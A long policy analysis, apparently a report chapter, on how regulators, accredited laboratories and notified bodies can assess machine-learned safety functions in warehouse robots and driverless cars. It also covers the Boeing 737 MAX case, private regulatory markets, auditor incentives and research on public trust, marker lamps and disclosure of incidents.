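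Japan raised related concerns at the October meeting in Sydney. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan said that end-to-end models respond flexibly to traffic and lower costs because they depend less on detailed maps. But outsiders can see little of how the models reach decisions, tests are hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the drafters identify the main issues, discuss whether these models need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters have an interim deadline for amendments at the end of October 2027 and a final one a year later.

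The audit should supplement tests of behaviour, and the Dutch proposal goes too far if it would remove them. The RDW's own procedure for end-to-end driver assistance is a better model because it includes road tests and an assessment of updates. For frequent updates, the authority could keep a set of recorded situations that the maker has never seen and automatically test every new version on them. It would need to replace some of the recordings each year, because a maker that learns its result 50 times a year could gradually fit its model to the test. Updates that passed could go out at once, but a person would have to decide on any that made a group of road users worse off.

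Staff at the authority would have to choose those recordings and judge the borderline results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027, but that document will not provide the staff for this work. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Sweden's delegate told the World Forum earlier in 2026 that it still needs to clarify how approval authorities and testing bodies should assess AI.

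## Accrediting assessors and equipping regulators

Choosing test recordings and judging borderline updates take skills that few testing companies or regulators have. A warehouse company that buys a robot usually can't tell whether the laboratory that tested its person detector was competent. Accreditation is meant to settle this by having a public body examine the laboratory on its customers' behalf.

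### The chain of accreditation

Each EU country has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the private organisations that check products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe the standards these organisations must meet, which depend on the work they do. The accreditation body is subject to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

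| Standard | Who must meet it | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | National accreditation body | Decides whether the organisations below are competent |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratory | Measures how often the detector misses a worker |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Examines the robot and its safeguards on site |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifier | Reviews the evidence and attests that the robot meets the requirements |
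| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management system certifier | Audits how the maker develops and updates the robot |

Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Teams from other countries visit each body, and the bodies that pass recognise each other's accreditations. No higher authority oversees the system, so it depends on the bodies being willing to criticise each other.

Accreditation is the preferred way for an organisation to prove its competence to the member state that designates it as a notified body, but accreditation alone does not give it that status.

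### What an accreditation visit checks

If a laboratory applies for accreditation to test person detectors, assessors visit to read its procedures, interview its staff and check that its light meters are calibrated. They trace a few old reports back to the raw data and watch the staff carry out a test. They also ask who owns the laboratory and whether it advises the companies whose products it tests. Once the laboratory is accredited, assessors have to return at least every two years.

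The visitors see only a small sample of the laboratory's work and don't retest the robots it has passed. Their decision also applies to particular methods. If a method includes no crouching workers, staff can follow it perfectly and still pass a detector that misses them. The visitors would notice the gap only if one of them knew enough about learned detectors to question the method.

A laboratory that wants to do new kinds of work has to extend its scope, the list of activities its accreditation covers. Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, requires an on-site assessment for one such extension under the new machinery regulation. According to its *Arrangements for bodies transitioning to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2024), INAB checks whether an applicant can judge its own competence and will accept only work it can handle. This check is sensible when the technology changes faster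 than the list.

### What assessors of learned components need

Assessors of learned components need to understand data labelling and know enough about sampling to notice when a dataset has too few images of a group, such as people wearing hooded coats. An engineer who has spent twenty years calculating failure rates for relays may never have had to judge whether a set of photographs represents conditions in a warehouse in January.

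Assessors also need access to more than the finished product. The law professor Gillian Hadfield points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that an evaluator who can only send questions to a chatbot cannot see which filters shape the answers, or whether the company changes the model afterwards. Robots are easier to assess in one respect, because an assessor can buy one and test it. But the assessor still needs the training records to judge whether the test resembles the training data too closely, and the logs to confirm that the robots in use run the tested version.

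Laboratories can check their results against each other by testing the same detector. Suppose a detector misses a worker in 0.5 per cent of approaches, and ten laboratories each stage 2,000 approaches. Each should find about ten misses, and if only chance causes the counts to vary, more than 95 per cent of such counts will fall between 4 and 17. A laboratory that finds 30 is probably staging the approaches differently, perhaps in poorer light.

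Agreement between laboratories doesn't prove that they are right, since all ten may have left crouching workers out of their tests. A harder test would be to send them a detector deliberately trained to miss people in one posture and see which laboratories find the fault. Such reference tests would have to change regularly, or the laboratories would learn the answers. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that accredited reviewers test whole robots in realistic scenarios, including whether a robot recognises when it should not act, but their scheme is an untested draft.

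The scope of a laboratory's accreditation should name the test method and its limits. A customer can learn what the laboratory has shown it can do from "miss rates of camera-based person detectors, indoors, by staged approaches", whereas "testing of AI" would cover almost anything. Certificates should be equally precise. The minutes of the European Commission's machinery expert group record a trade union institute's comment that some protective devices had worked only if workers wore special "detectable" clothing. A warehouse manager unaware of such a condition may rely on a certificate that doesn't apply to her staff.

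### Why a management certificate does not certify a robot

Companies can also be certified for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers. BSI, Britain's standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that this certification market is new and that certifiers' staff need specific competence.

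The certificate applies to an organisation, which may provide, develop or just use AI (IEC, 2025), so a warehouse company could hold one without having built any AI. An auditor of the robot's maker might confirm that somebody reviews the training data and tests every update, but would not measure what the detector misses.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, say a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 is not competent to assess technical systems. Where a notified body approves a machine maker's quality system instead of each design, European accreditation bodies recommend requiring auditors to have product knowledge too.

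The opposite gap occurs when a notified body examines a design without auditing the maker's quality system. Its certificate can last up to five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), and the maker may replace a good detector many times in that period. Jacobs and colleagues argue that learned or opaque systems need both kinds of assessment, as well as surveillance while they are in use. They are right about components that makers update often, but a detector that is never updated depends much less on how well its maker manages change.

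### Europe's capacity to assess learned safety functions

From January 2027, machine makers must have a notified body assess some learned safety functions. In April 2025 Ireland asked the European Commission whether a machine with such a function would need two notified bodies, one for machinery and one for AI, and the Commission had no definite answer. Under the notified bodies' own later guidance, a machinery body that does this work must meet the AI Act's rules on independence and expertise but does not need full designation under that Act.

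That guidance predates the EU's decision in July 2026 to stop applying the AI Act directly to machinery. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must now reflect in machinery law. The list includes provisions on the product and its maker but omits the article on assessors' competence. Machinery law's general rules still require notified bodies to be competent, but the explicit duty to employ people who understand AI and data will not carry over unless lawmakers add it.

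The guidance gives no figure for how many bodies may assess learned safety functions. A count of all bodies designated under the regulation would be misleading, because a body's designation may cover only vehicle lifts or chainsaws. Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as 'Notified Body'* (2025) reports a designation under the new regulation, but a robot maker would still have to look up the designation's scope in NANDO, the EU's database of notified bodies. VDMA, the German machine makers' association, wants the database to show subcontracting too, which would reveal whether a body does its AI assessments itself.

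The clearest warnings of a shortage come from the medical device sector. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the sector's association of notified bodies said in October 2025 that a lack of reviewers for AI devices could "massively hinder" the AI Act. An earlier position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), blamed slow national designation procedures and proposed relying on notified bodies' existing approvals for medical software. Notified bodies would benefit from an easier procedure, but the delay they describe is plausible.

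Evidence for machinery is thinner. Few machines seem to use AI for safety so far, which limits both demand for assessment and assessors' experience. Manufacturers' associations expected notified bodies to interpret the rules differently from one another. In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), they asked the EU to delay compulsory assessment until at least 24 months after official guidance was finished, but the July 2026 amendments did not grant the delay. The immediate risk may therefore be that a few inexperienced bodies make inconsistent decisions, and queues may form later if learned safety functions become common.

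### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators need enough assessors, and those assessors need the facts about the systems they assess. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal authority to approve the design. US law allows it to delegate much of the checking to a manufacturer's own employees, who act for the FAA while the company pays them. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes the FAA's oversight as "grossly underfunded and inadequate", and notes that government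 inspectors had reported the problem repeatedly before the crashes.

MCAS began as a limited function for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots needed later told government investigators that they had not known.

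Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, which left MCAS out of its report. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this result, but none reported it to the agency.

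Congress changed the law in December 2020 to require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that alter the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new feature. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

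The case is limited evidence about robots. MCAS had no learned component, and Boeing's own employees checked it, so the crashes do not show that independent, accredited assessors would fail in the same way. However, anyone who assesses one part of a machine needs to be told when the rest of it changes. If the warehouse robot's maker raised the top speed from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second, the detector would have to report a worker from about 4.3 metres away. A laboratory that had tested it at 3 metres would need to know about the change, even though the detector itself was the same.

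The assessor also needs a way to report a bad result to the regulator without going through the maker. The regulator then has to share the information internally, which the FAA failed to do with what its flight-test staff knew. The Cruise collision later showed how much can depend on what a company chooses to disclose.

### Experts, shared facilities and sandboxes

The most direct remedy is for regulators to employ their own experts. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can compete with AI companies for engineers, or that civil servants would have the incentive to invent new ways of testing AI. A regulator of robots has a smaller task, because it only needs to choose good tests, repeat a few critical ones and recognise a weak argument. It doesn't need to build a better detector than the maker's. A dozen specialists shared between the regulators for workplaces, roads and medical devices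 could do much of this, although they would be too few to examine every product.

Independent assessors can handle more products, but they also need test facilities. A test warehouse with adjustable racks, lighting and moving dummies is too expensive for a small laboratory to build for a few customers a year. The EU and its member states already co-finance shared facilities where companies can test AI for factories, farms, hospitals and cities. These sites could also hold the reference detectors and recordings. But if developers use the same site to prepare for approval, somebody has to keep the approval tests secret from them.

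A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under temporary conditions that the regulator has agreed to. Regulators can use it to learn about a new machine before writing permanent rules for it. Japan let companies try delivery robots on public streets under special permission, then changed its traffic law in 2023 to allow small, remotely supervised robots on pavements at up to 6 km/h. This suggests that trials can lead to workable rules, though Japan might have written similar rules without the trials.

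The best-measured results from regulatory sandboxes come from finance. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms accepted into the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards. The extra capital helps start-ups, but it does not show that customers were better protected. A robot sandbox could produce better evidence if the regulator published every trial's operating hours, near misses and design changes, including those of companies that dropped out. The regulator should also avoid presenting admission as an endorsement, because investors and customers may treat it as one.

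### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose a more radical change. Under their plan, a government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. Each private regulator would write detailed requirements, monitor its customers and penalise violations. The government would measure the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fell short.

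Unlike a notified body, which checks products against requirements that other people wrote, a private regulator would write its own requirements and have a commercial reason to devise better ones. It might analyse data from every warehouse robot it oversees to find where near misses cluster. A government would also supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

The obvious objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator that loses its licence loses its whole market, and that competitors have a reason to expose cheating. She thinks industry capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, and may be less likely. But Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning of what private intermediaries can do without proper oversight. Both also had ties to AI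 companies when they wrote the 2023 paper, and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations.

The closest existing model Hadfield describes is FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities brokers under a government agency's supervision. It can fine or expel its members, but it has no competitors, so we can learn little from its record about the effects of competition.

For robots, the harder problem is measuring the outcome. Suppose the government allows one serious injury per million operating hours, and each private regulator oversees 500 robots that together run 3 million hours a year. A regulator that exactly meets the limit would average three serious injuries a year, and one whose robots cause injuries at twice the allowed rate would average six. But the first would still have six or more in about 8 per cent of years, and the second would have three or fewer in about 15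 per cent. If the government revoked a licence after one bad year, it could be punishing bad luck, but workers would remain at risk while it waited to be certain.

Larger fleets would make the figures more reliable but could leave room for only one or two regulators, and the threat to revoke a regulator's licence is weak if its customers have no other regulator to switch to. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and say that their model won't suit every setting. The model seems a poor fit for warehouse robots at present and would work better for driverless cars, which drive enough miles to produce useful crash rates.

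### Who pays the assessor

Private regulators and notified bodies have the same conflict of interest, because the company being assessed chooses and pays them. Accreditation rules forbid assessors from designing or advising on the products they assess, but can't remove their incentive to keep a customer.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. In a randomised trial with 473 factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

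The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A regulator of robots could still copy the arrangement by charging makers a levy, assigning an accredited assessor and having a second laboratory repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests would require only two competent bodies, but assigning assessors at random would require several, and Europe may not yet have that many for safety functions based on machine learning.

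The other common objection is cost. A hypothetical €60,000 assessment would add €60 to the cost of each robot for a maker that sells 1,000, but €20,000 each for a firm that builds three for its own warehouse. Shared facilities and a levy based on sales would help the small firm. It could also choose the fixed speed limit near the racks instead of relying on the detector for safety.

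## Building public trust

A worker who shares an aisle with a warehouse robot will probably never read its safety case or meet the people who assessed it, but she still has to decide every day whether to walk in front of it. Passengers and pedestrians are in the same position with driverless cars. Regulators often hope that approval will reassure these people, but it should reassure them only if it was sound.

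### Trust that matches performance

The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which is whether somebody deserves it. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argues that trust benefits the people who place it only if they place it well. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*

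Trust in a machine should match its performance. A worker who trusts a warehouse robot too much may step out just in front of it, expecting it to stop in time, while one who trusts it too little may press the emergency stop whenever it approaches, or campaign to keep forklifts that injure twice as many people as the robot does. A publicity campaign might calm the worried worker, but it would also make the overly trusting one more likely to step out.

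People also trust the machine, its maker and its regulator for different reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* distinguishes trust from reliance. We can rely on a chair, but on one account we can trust only somebody who has made a commitment. On that account, a worker relies on a robot's brakes and trusts the maker to tell her if they are faulty. Test results and near misses are evidence about the machine, while a record of prompt disclosure is evidence about the maker. A regulator earns trust partly by refusing and withdrawing approvals.

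People can lose trust in a technology, the company behind it or its regulator without losing trust in the others. A software recall could correct how Cruise's cars responded to a collision, but not the company's failure to tell regulators what had happened. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, many countries grounded the aircraft before the US regulator did, which suggests that other regulators no longer automatically accepted its judgement.

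### What people tell pollsters

*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In the survey, 71 per cent expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in such a car, and only 7 per cent expected to feel extremely or very comfortable.

Many people also think driverless cars are dangerous. For *Driverless Cars* (2026), the polling company YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens in May which was currently safer to ride in. Of these, 65 per cent chose a car driven by an average person and 7 per cent chose a driverless car. In the insurers' study, however, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. These results do not necessarily show that the public has too little trust in driverless cars. The poll asked about driverless cars in general, while the crash data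 cover one company on city streets, so a respondent thinking of a newer company may have been right.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. In the same survey, 29 per cent said they would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, and 31 per cent would support driverless taxis in their own town. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, adds that it is easy to say we distrust something, and that we often go on using it. A paid ride is therefore better evidence of trust than a survey answer. But she accepts that behaviour is poor evidence where people have no choice, and pedestrians cannot opt out of the traffic. In the YouGov survey, 62 per cent said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, about the same share as said they would feel unsafe as a passenger.

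Britons seem even warier of driverless taxis than Americans. In YouGov polls, 79 per cent of 1,000 British adults trusted them "not very much" or "not at all", compared with 74 per cent of 1,002 American adults. GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a June survey of 1,053 people for the Greater London Authority, found 42 per cent of Londoners opposed to driverless taxis and 29 per cent in favour.

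Some of this opposition has nothing to do with safety. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons fear job losses most. A safety case cannot address that fear, and a regulator should not treat it as a misunderstanding of the crash data.

Pollsters ask much less about robots at work. In a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people, published in February 2025, more than 60 per cent viewed robots and artificial intelligence at work positively. But the question combined the two, so the result cannot show whether people would feel safe working beside a 300 kg robot.

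### Does riding in one change people's minds?

In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. J.D. Power (2024) also found higher confidence among robotaxi riders (76 per cent) than in the general population (20 per cent), and concluded that experience is a main source of trust.

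These comparisons can't establish that riding changes people's minds, because people who already like the idea are more likely to try it. Only 5 per cent of Pew's respondents had taken a ride. If riding had changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride, which is quite possible for an unfamiliar service in a few cities. J.D. Power's figure for non-riders in cities with robotaxis, 34 per cent, is less open to this objection, although those cities may differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

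Trends over time are less encouraging than the comparison of riders with non-riders. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis. JD Power (2026) reports that 58 per cent of US consumers could correctly identify full automation, up from 43 per cent in 2024, but that confidence had not kept pace.

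### Experiments on trust

Experiments can distinguish causal effects from selection effects, but most use simulators, imagined products or small groups of participants. They also tend to measure whether trust rose, which is easier than determining whether the rise was justified.

Certification labels seem to raise trust. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) showed 302 people descriptions of AI systems with and without a label, and the label increased both trust and willingness to use the system. But the descriptions did not represent systems of differing quality, so the study could not test whether the label helped people tell good systems from bad ones. Superficial features can also raise trust. Adam Waytz and colleagues (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator and found that they trusted an automated car more if it had a name and a human voice, although it drove no better.

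Explanations have mixed effects. In a simulator study of 64 people by Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015), drivers performed better when the car gave a reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead, than when it only announced that it was braking. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's advice on reading and reasoning tasks, whether or not the advice was right.

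People can react too strongly or too weakly to visible errors. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster who made larger ones. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, taking half of them the wrong way first. When smoke filled the corridor in a staged fire, all 26 still followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in.

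Direct experience can also raise people's trust without making it better justified. Christian Gold and colleagues (2015) had 72 people use a simulated automated car that sometimes handed control back to them. They reported more trust afterwards, even though they had just seen the automation reach its limits.

The most useful result for a regulator comes from Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013), who tested 59 drivers in simulated snow. Drivers who could see a display of the car's estimate of its own ability to drive trusted the car less than the others did, and on average took control faster when they had to. Their trust had probably become more accurate, but a survey would have counted the display as a failure because trust fell.

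A regulator could test its own measures in the same way. It could give workers the public information about two warehouse robots, one of which often fails to detect crouching people, and ask where they would be willing to kneel. Good information would make them trust the safer robot more and the other one less.

### Publishing safety cases and incidents

The most detailed advice on earning public trust in driverless cars comes from *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. The report recommends publishing an accessible summary of each vehicle's safety case that clearly states what the vehicle can and cannot do. It also recommends that the regulator publish regular safety reports, covering incidents and what was done about them.

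One good argument for publishing a summary at approval is that companies would then find it harder to describe the operating domain differently to different audiences. The Centre points out that they gain from playing down the domain's limits in advertising and, when sued, from claiming it was narrow.

The summary has to be usable, however. O'Neill observes that institutions produced more and more accountability paperwork over the same decades in which reported trust declined. She suspects that much of it gave outsiders nothing they could judge. For the warehouse robot, a notice at the end of each aisle might be worth more than a hundred published pages:

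> This robot slows down when its camera detects you. It may not detect you if you are wearing a hood in poor light. It cannot stop in time if you step out directly in front of it.

Clear evidence shows that people want openness. In a survey cited by the Centre, 91 per cent of 4,860 members of the British public agreed that companies must be able to explain what their vehicles did. The evidence that publishing information makes products safer is weaker. When Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades, an early study found 20 per cent fewer hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but researchers who later reanalysed the data found no convincing effect.

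IEEE 7001, a technical standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers completed in 2021, helps regulators specify how much transparency they want. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes. For users, level 1 requires a manual with example situations. At level 3, users can ask why the machine has just done something, and at level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation.

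A buyer could therefore demand level 4 for the warehouse supervisor and good logs for investigators, without requiring explanations for every passer-by. But the levels describe only what information is available, so a dangerous robot could score highly. Bansal's result also suggests that a fluent explanation may persuade people when it shouldn't.

### Investigations and compensation

The Centre recommends that an independent unit investigate serious incidents and publish the evidence. In the British survey, 92 per cent agreed that investigators must have access to all the data after a collision. Aviation has worked this way for decades, but nobody can say how much investigations have contributed to its safety record because so much else about flying has also improved. The stronger argument for an independent unit is that a company under suspicion, as Cruise was, cannot clear itself.

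Investigators learn more if witnesses are not afraid of punishment, which is why aviation investigators try to avoid assigning blame. The public also wants someone held responsible for the harm. A regulator can meet both needs by keeping the investigation separate from prosecution and compensation, as long as victims do not have to wait years for those proceedings to finish.

In YouGov's May survey, 40 per cent of Americans named confusion over liability as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. Neither finding proves that clearer liability would increase people's trust or make that trust more accurate.

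Liability rules give a company a financial reason to be trustworthy, even if the public never hears about them. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer normally pays people injured in an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, so victims do not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

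### Consulting the people nearby

The Centre says companies should talk to local communities before a trial and let those discussions affect where, when and how fast the vehicles run. It also proposes an advisory committee that includes lay members and an expert on disability. The main argument for this is fairness, since people near a trial bear some of its risk without having agreed to it.

Consultation can also find hazards. The Greater London Authority's poll found that disabled Londoners were more likely than others to worry about how driverless taxis would respond to unexpected situations. A poll cannot explain why, but a meeting with wheelchair users might reveal that they often have to use the road to get round a blocked pavement. Engineers could then test how the taxis respond. In the warehouse, pickers know which shelves make them crouch. If the maker had asked them before choosing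 its test groups, it might have found the weakness in its retrained detector sooner. A consultation that changes nothing will probably, and rightly, reduce trust.

### Marker lamps

Road users often settle who goes first with eye contact or a wave. ADAC (2025), the German motoring club, points out that this fails when the person in the driving seat is not driving. It wants automated vehicles to carry uniform marker lights visible from all sides.

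Japan proposed technical requirements for marker lamps on automated vehicles at the United Nations in October 2026. The lamps would be compulsory at the front and rear, and would stay lit without flashing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan cited surveys in which about 70 per cent of respondents in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a vehicle was in automated mode. That figure may come from an earlier survey. UNECE's *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) records that Japan presented a survey of drivers in the same four countries in April 2025. If so, the figure excludes pedestrians who do not drive.

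Public support for the lamps also does not show that they make people safer. Industry representatives argue in UNECE's *UN R48* that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads. They also fear that the lamps would help people attack automated vehicles or rob their cargo, and that others could fit fake ones. Mercedes-Benz tested the lamps on public roads in the United States and Germany, and reports in *ADS Marker Lamps* that they did not impede traffic or cause unnecessary risk. That answers part of the objection, but it is a manufacturer's study of its own equipment, and finding no harm does not establish a safety benefit.

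GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working draft from September, leaves the question open. It sets requirements for blue-green lamps on vehicles that have them, but tentatively allows countries to prohibit the lamps. The sensible next step is a trial that compares how pedestrians and drivers behave around the same vehicles with the lamps on and off. Until then, the best argument for lamps is that people have a right to know what they are sharing the road with, which the Centre also accepts.

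The Centre warns that more informative signals can become an excuse for unsafe practices, by making pedestrians responsible for understanding them. Suppose the warehouse robot had a green light that came on whenever its detector found a person. Workers would soon learn to step out when they saw it, and the maker might blame anyone who stepped out when it was off.

### Who bears the risk

People may reasonably distrust a machine that reduces injuries overall if it increases their own risk. In an invented town, driverless cars replace most human drivers:

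| Injuries per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 |

If self-driving cars reduced injuries by 40 per cent overall but raised pedestrians' risk by half, a company could truthfully advertise the reduction, but a pedestrian would be right to object. The Centre notes that something similar has happened with ordinary cars in the United States, where roads have on average become safer for drivers since 2000 but more dangerous for pedestrians.

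Separate figures for each group can help, but they are unreliable when a group is small. If two wheelchair users a year were injured before the change and four afterwards, the rate might have doubled, but chance alone would produce four or more injuries in about one year in seven even if the underlying rate had stayed at two. A regulator therefore has to require staged tests with wheelchairs, children and people in unusual postures rather than wait for injury statistics. The Centre also wants companies to report how well their training data match the place where the system is used, because people whom the cameras rarely record may be missing from the data.

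Counting injuries by group also requires somebody to record people's ages or disabilities. In London, only 17 per cent of people trust driverless taxi companies to collect and analyse their personal data. An independent investigation unit could hold these records and publish only the totals.

Robots can also harm workers in less obvious ways. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, and found that those with robots had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones. One likely reason is that robots take over heavy work and leave people with faster, more repetitive tasks. The minor injuries need not involve a collision, so a safety case that covers only collisions could miss them.

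It is also unfair to make people at risk responsible for being detectable. The Centre says that developers should never require pedestrians or cyclists to carry or wear anything to make themselves detectable. An employer can require high-visibility vests in a warehouse, but the maker should still test the robot with someone who isn't wearing one.

### Trade secrets and alarm

Companies object that disclosure would help their competitors. The concern is legitimate for source code, training data and detailed designs, which can cost a great deal to produce. In the British survey, 68 per cent wanted companies to publish the full details of how their AI works, while 12 per cent preferred to let companies keep them private. The majority probably could not use all the information it asks for, since few pedestrians could judge a car's safety from its neural network's parameters.

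Most of the information the public can use is not secret. A competitor gains little from learning that a warehouse robot sometimes fails to detect workers in hooded coats, or that it must therefore slow down in dim aisles. The regulator and investigators can see confidential material under a duty of secrecy, while the public sees the company's claims, the system's limits and any incidents. A company that says these are trade secrets should have to persuade the regulator item by item.

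The other objection is that publishing incidents will frighten people away from machines that would save lives. This can happen, especially if the figures lack context. Suppose one company reports 30 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 5 in 2 million. Journalists would probably blame the first company, although the second crashes about four times as often per mile. Standard mileage reports, which the insurers' researchers want, would correct this. Hiding the crashes would protect both companies, including the worse one.

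A regulator can reasonably delay publishing some details of a fault. If a sticker on a road sign could make a car ignore the sign, publishing the method before the maker has fixed the fault would endanger people. The regulator could restrict the cars immediately, announce the restriction, and set a date for publishing the remaining details.
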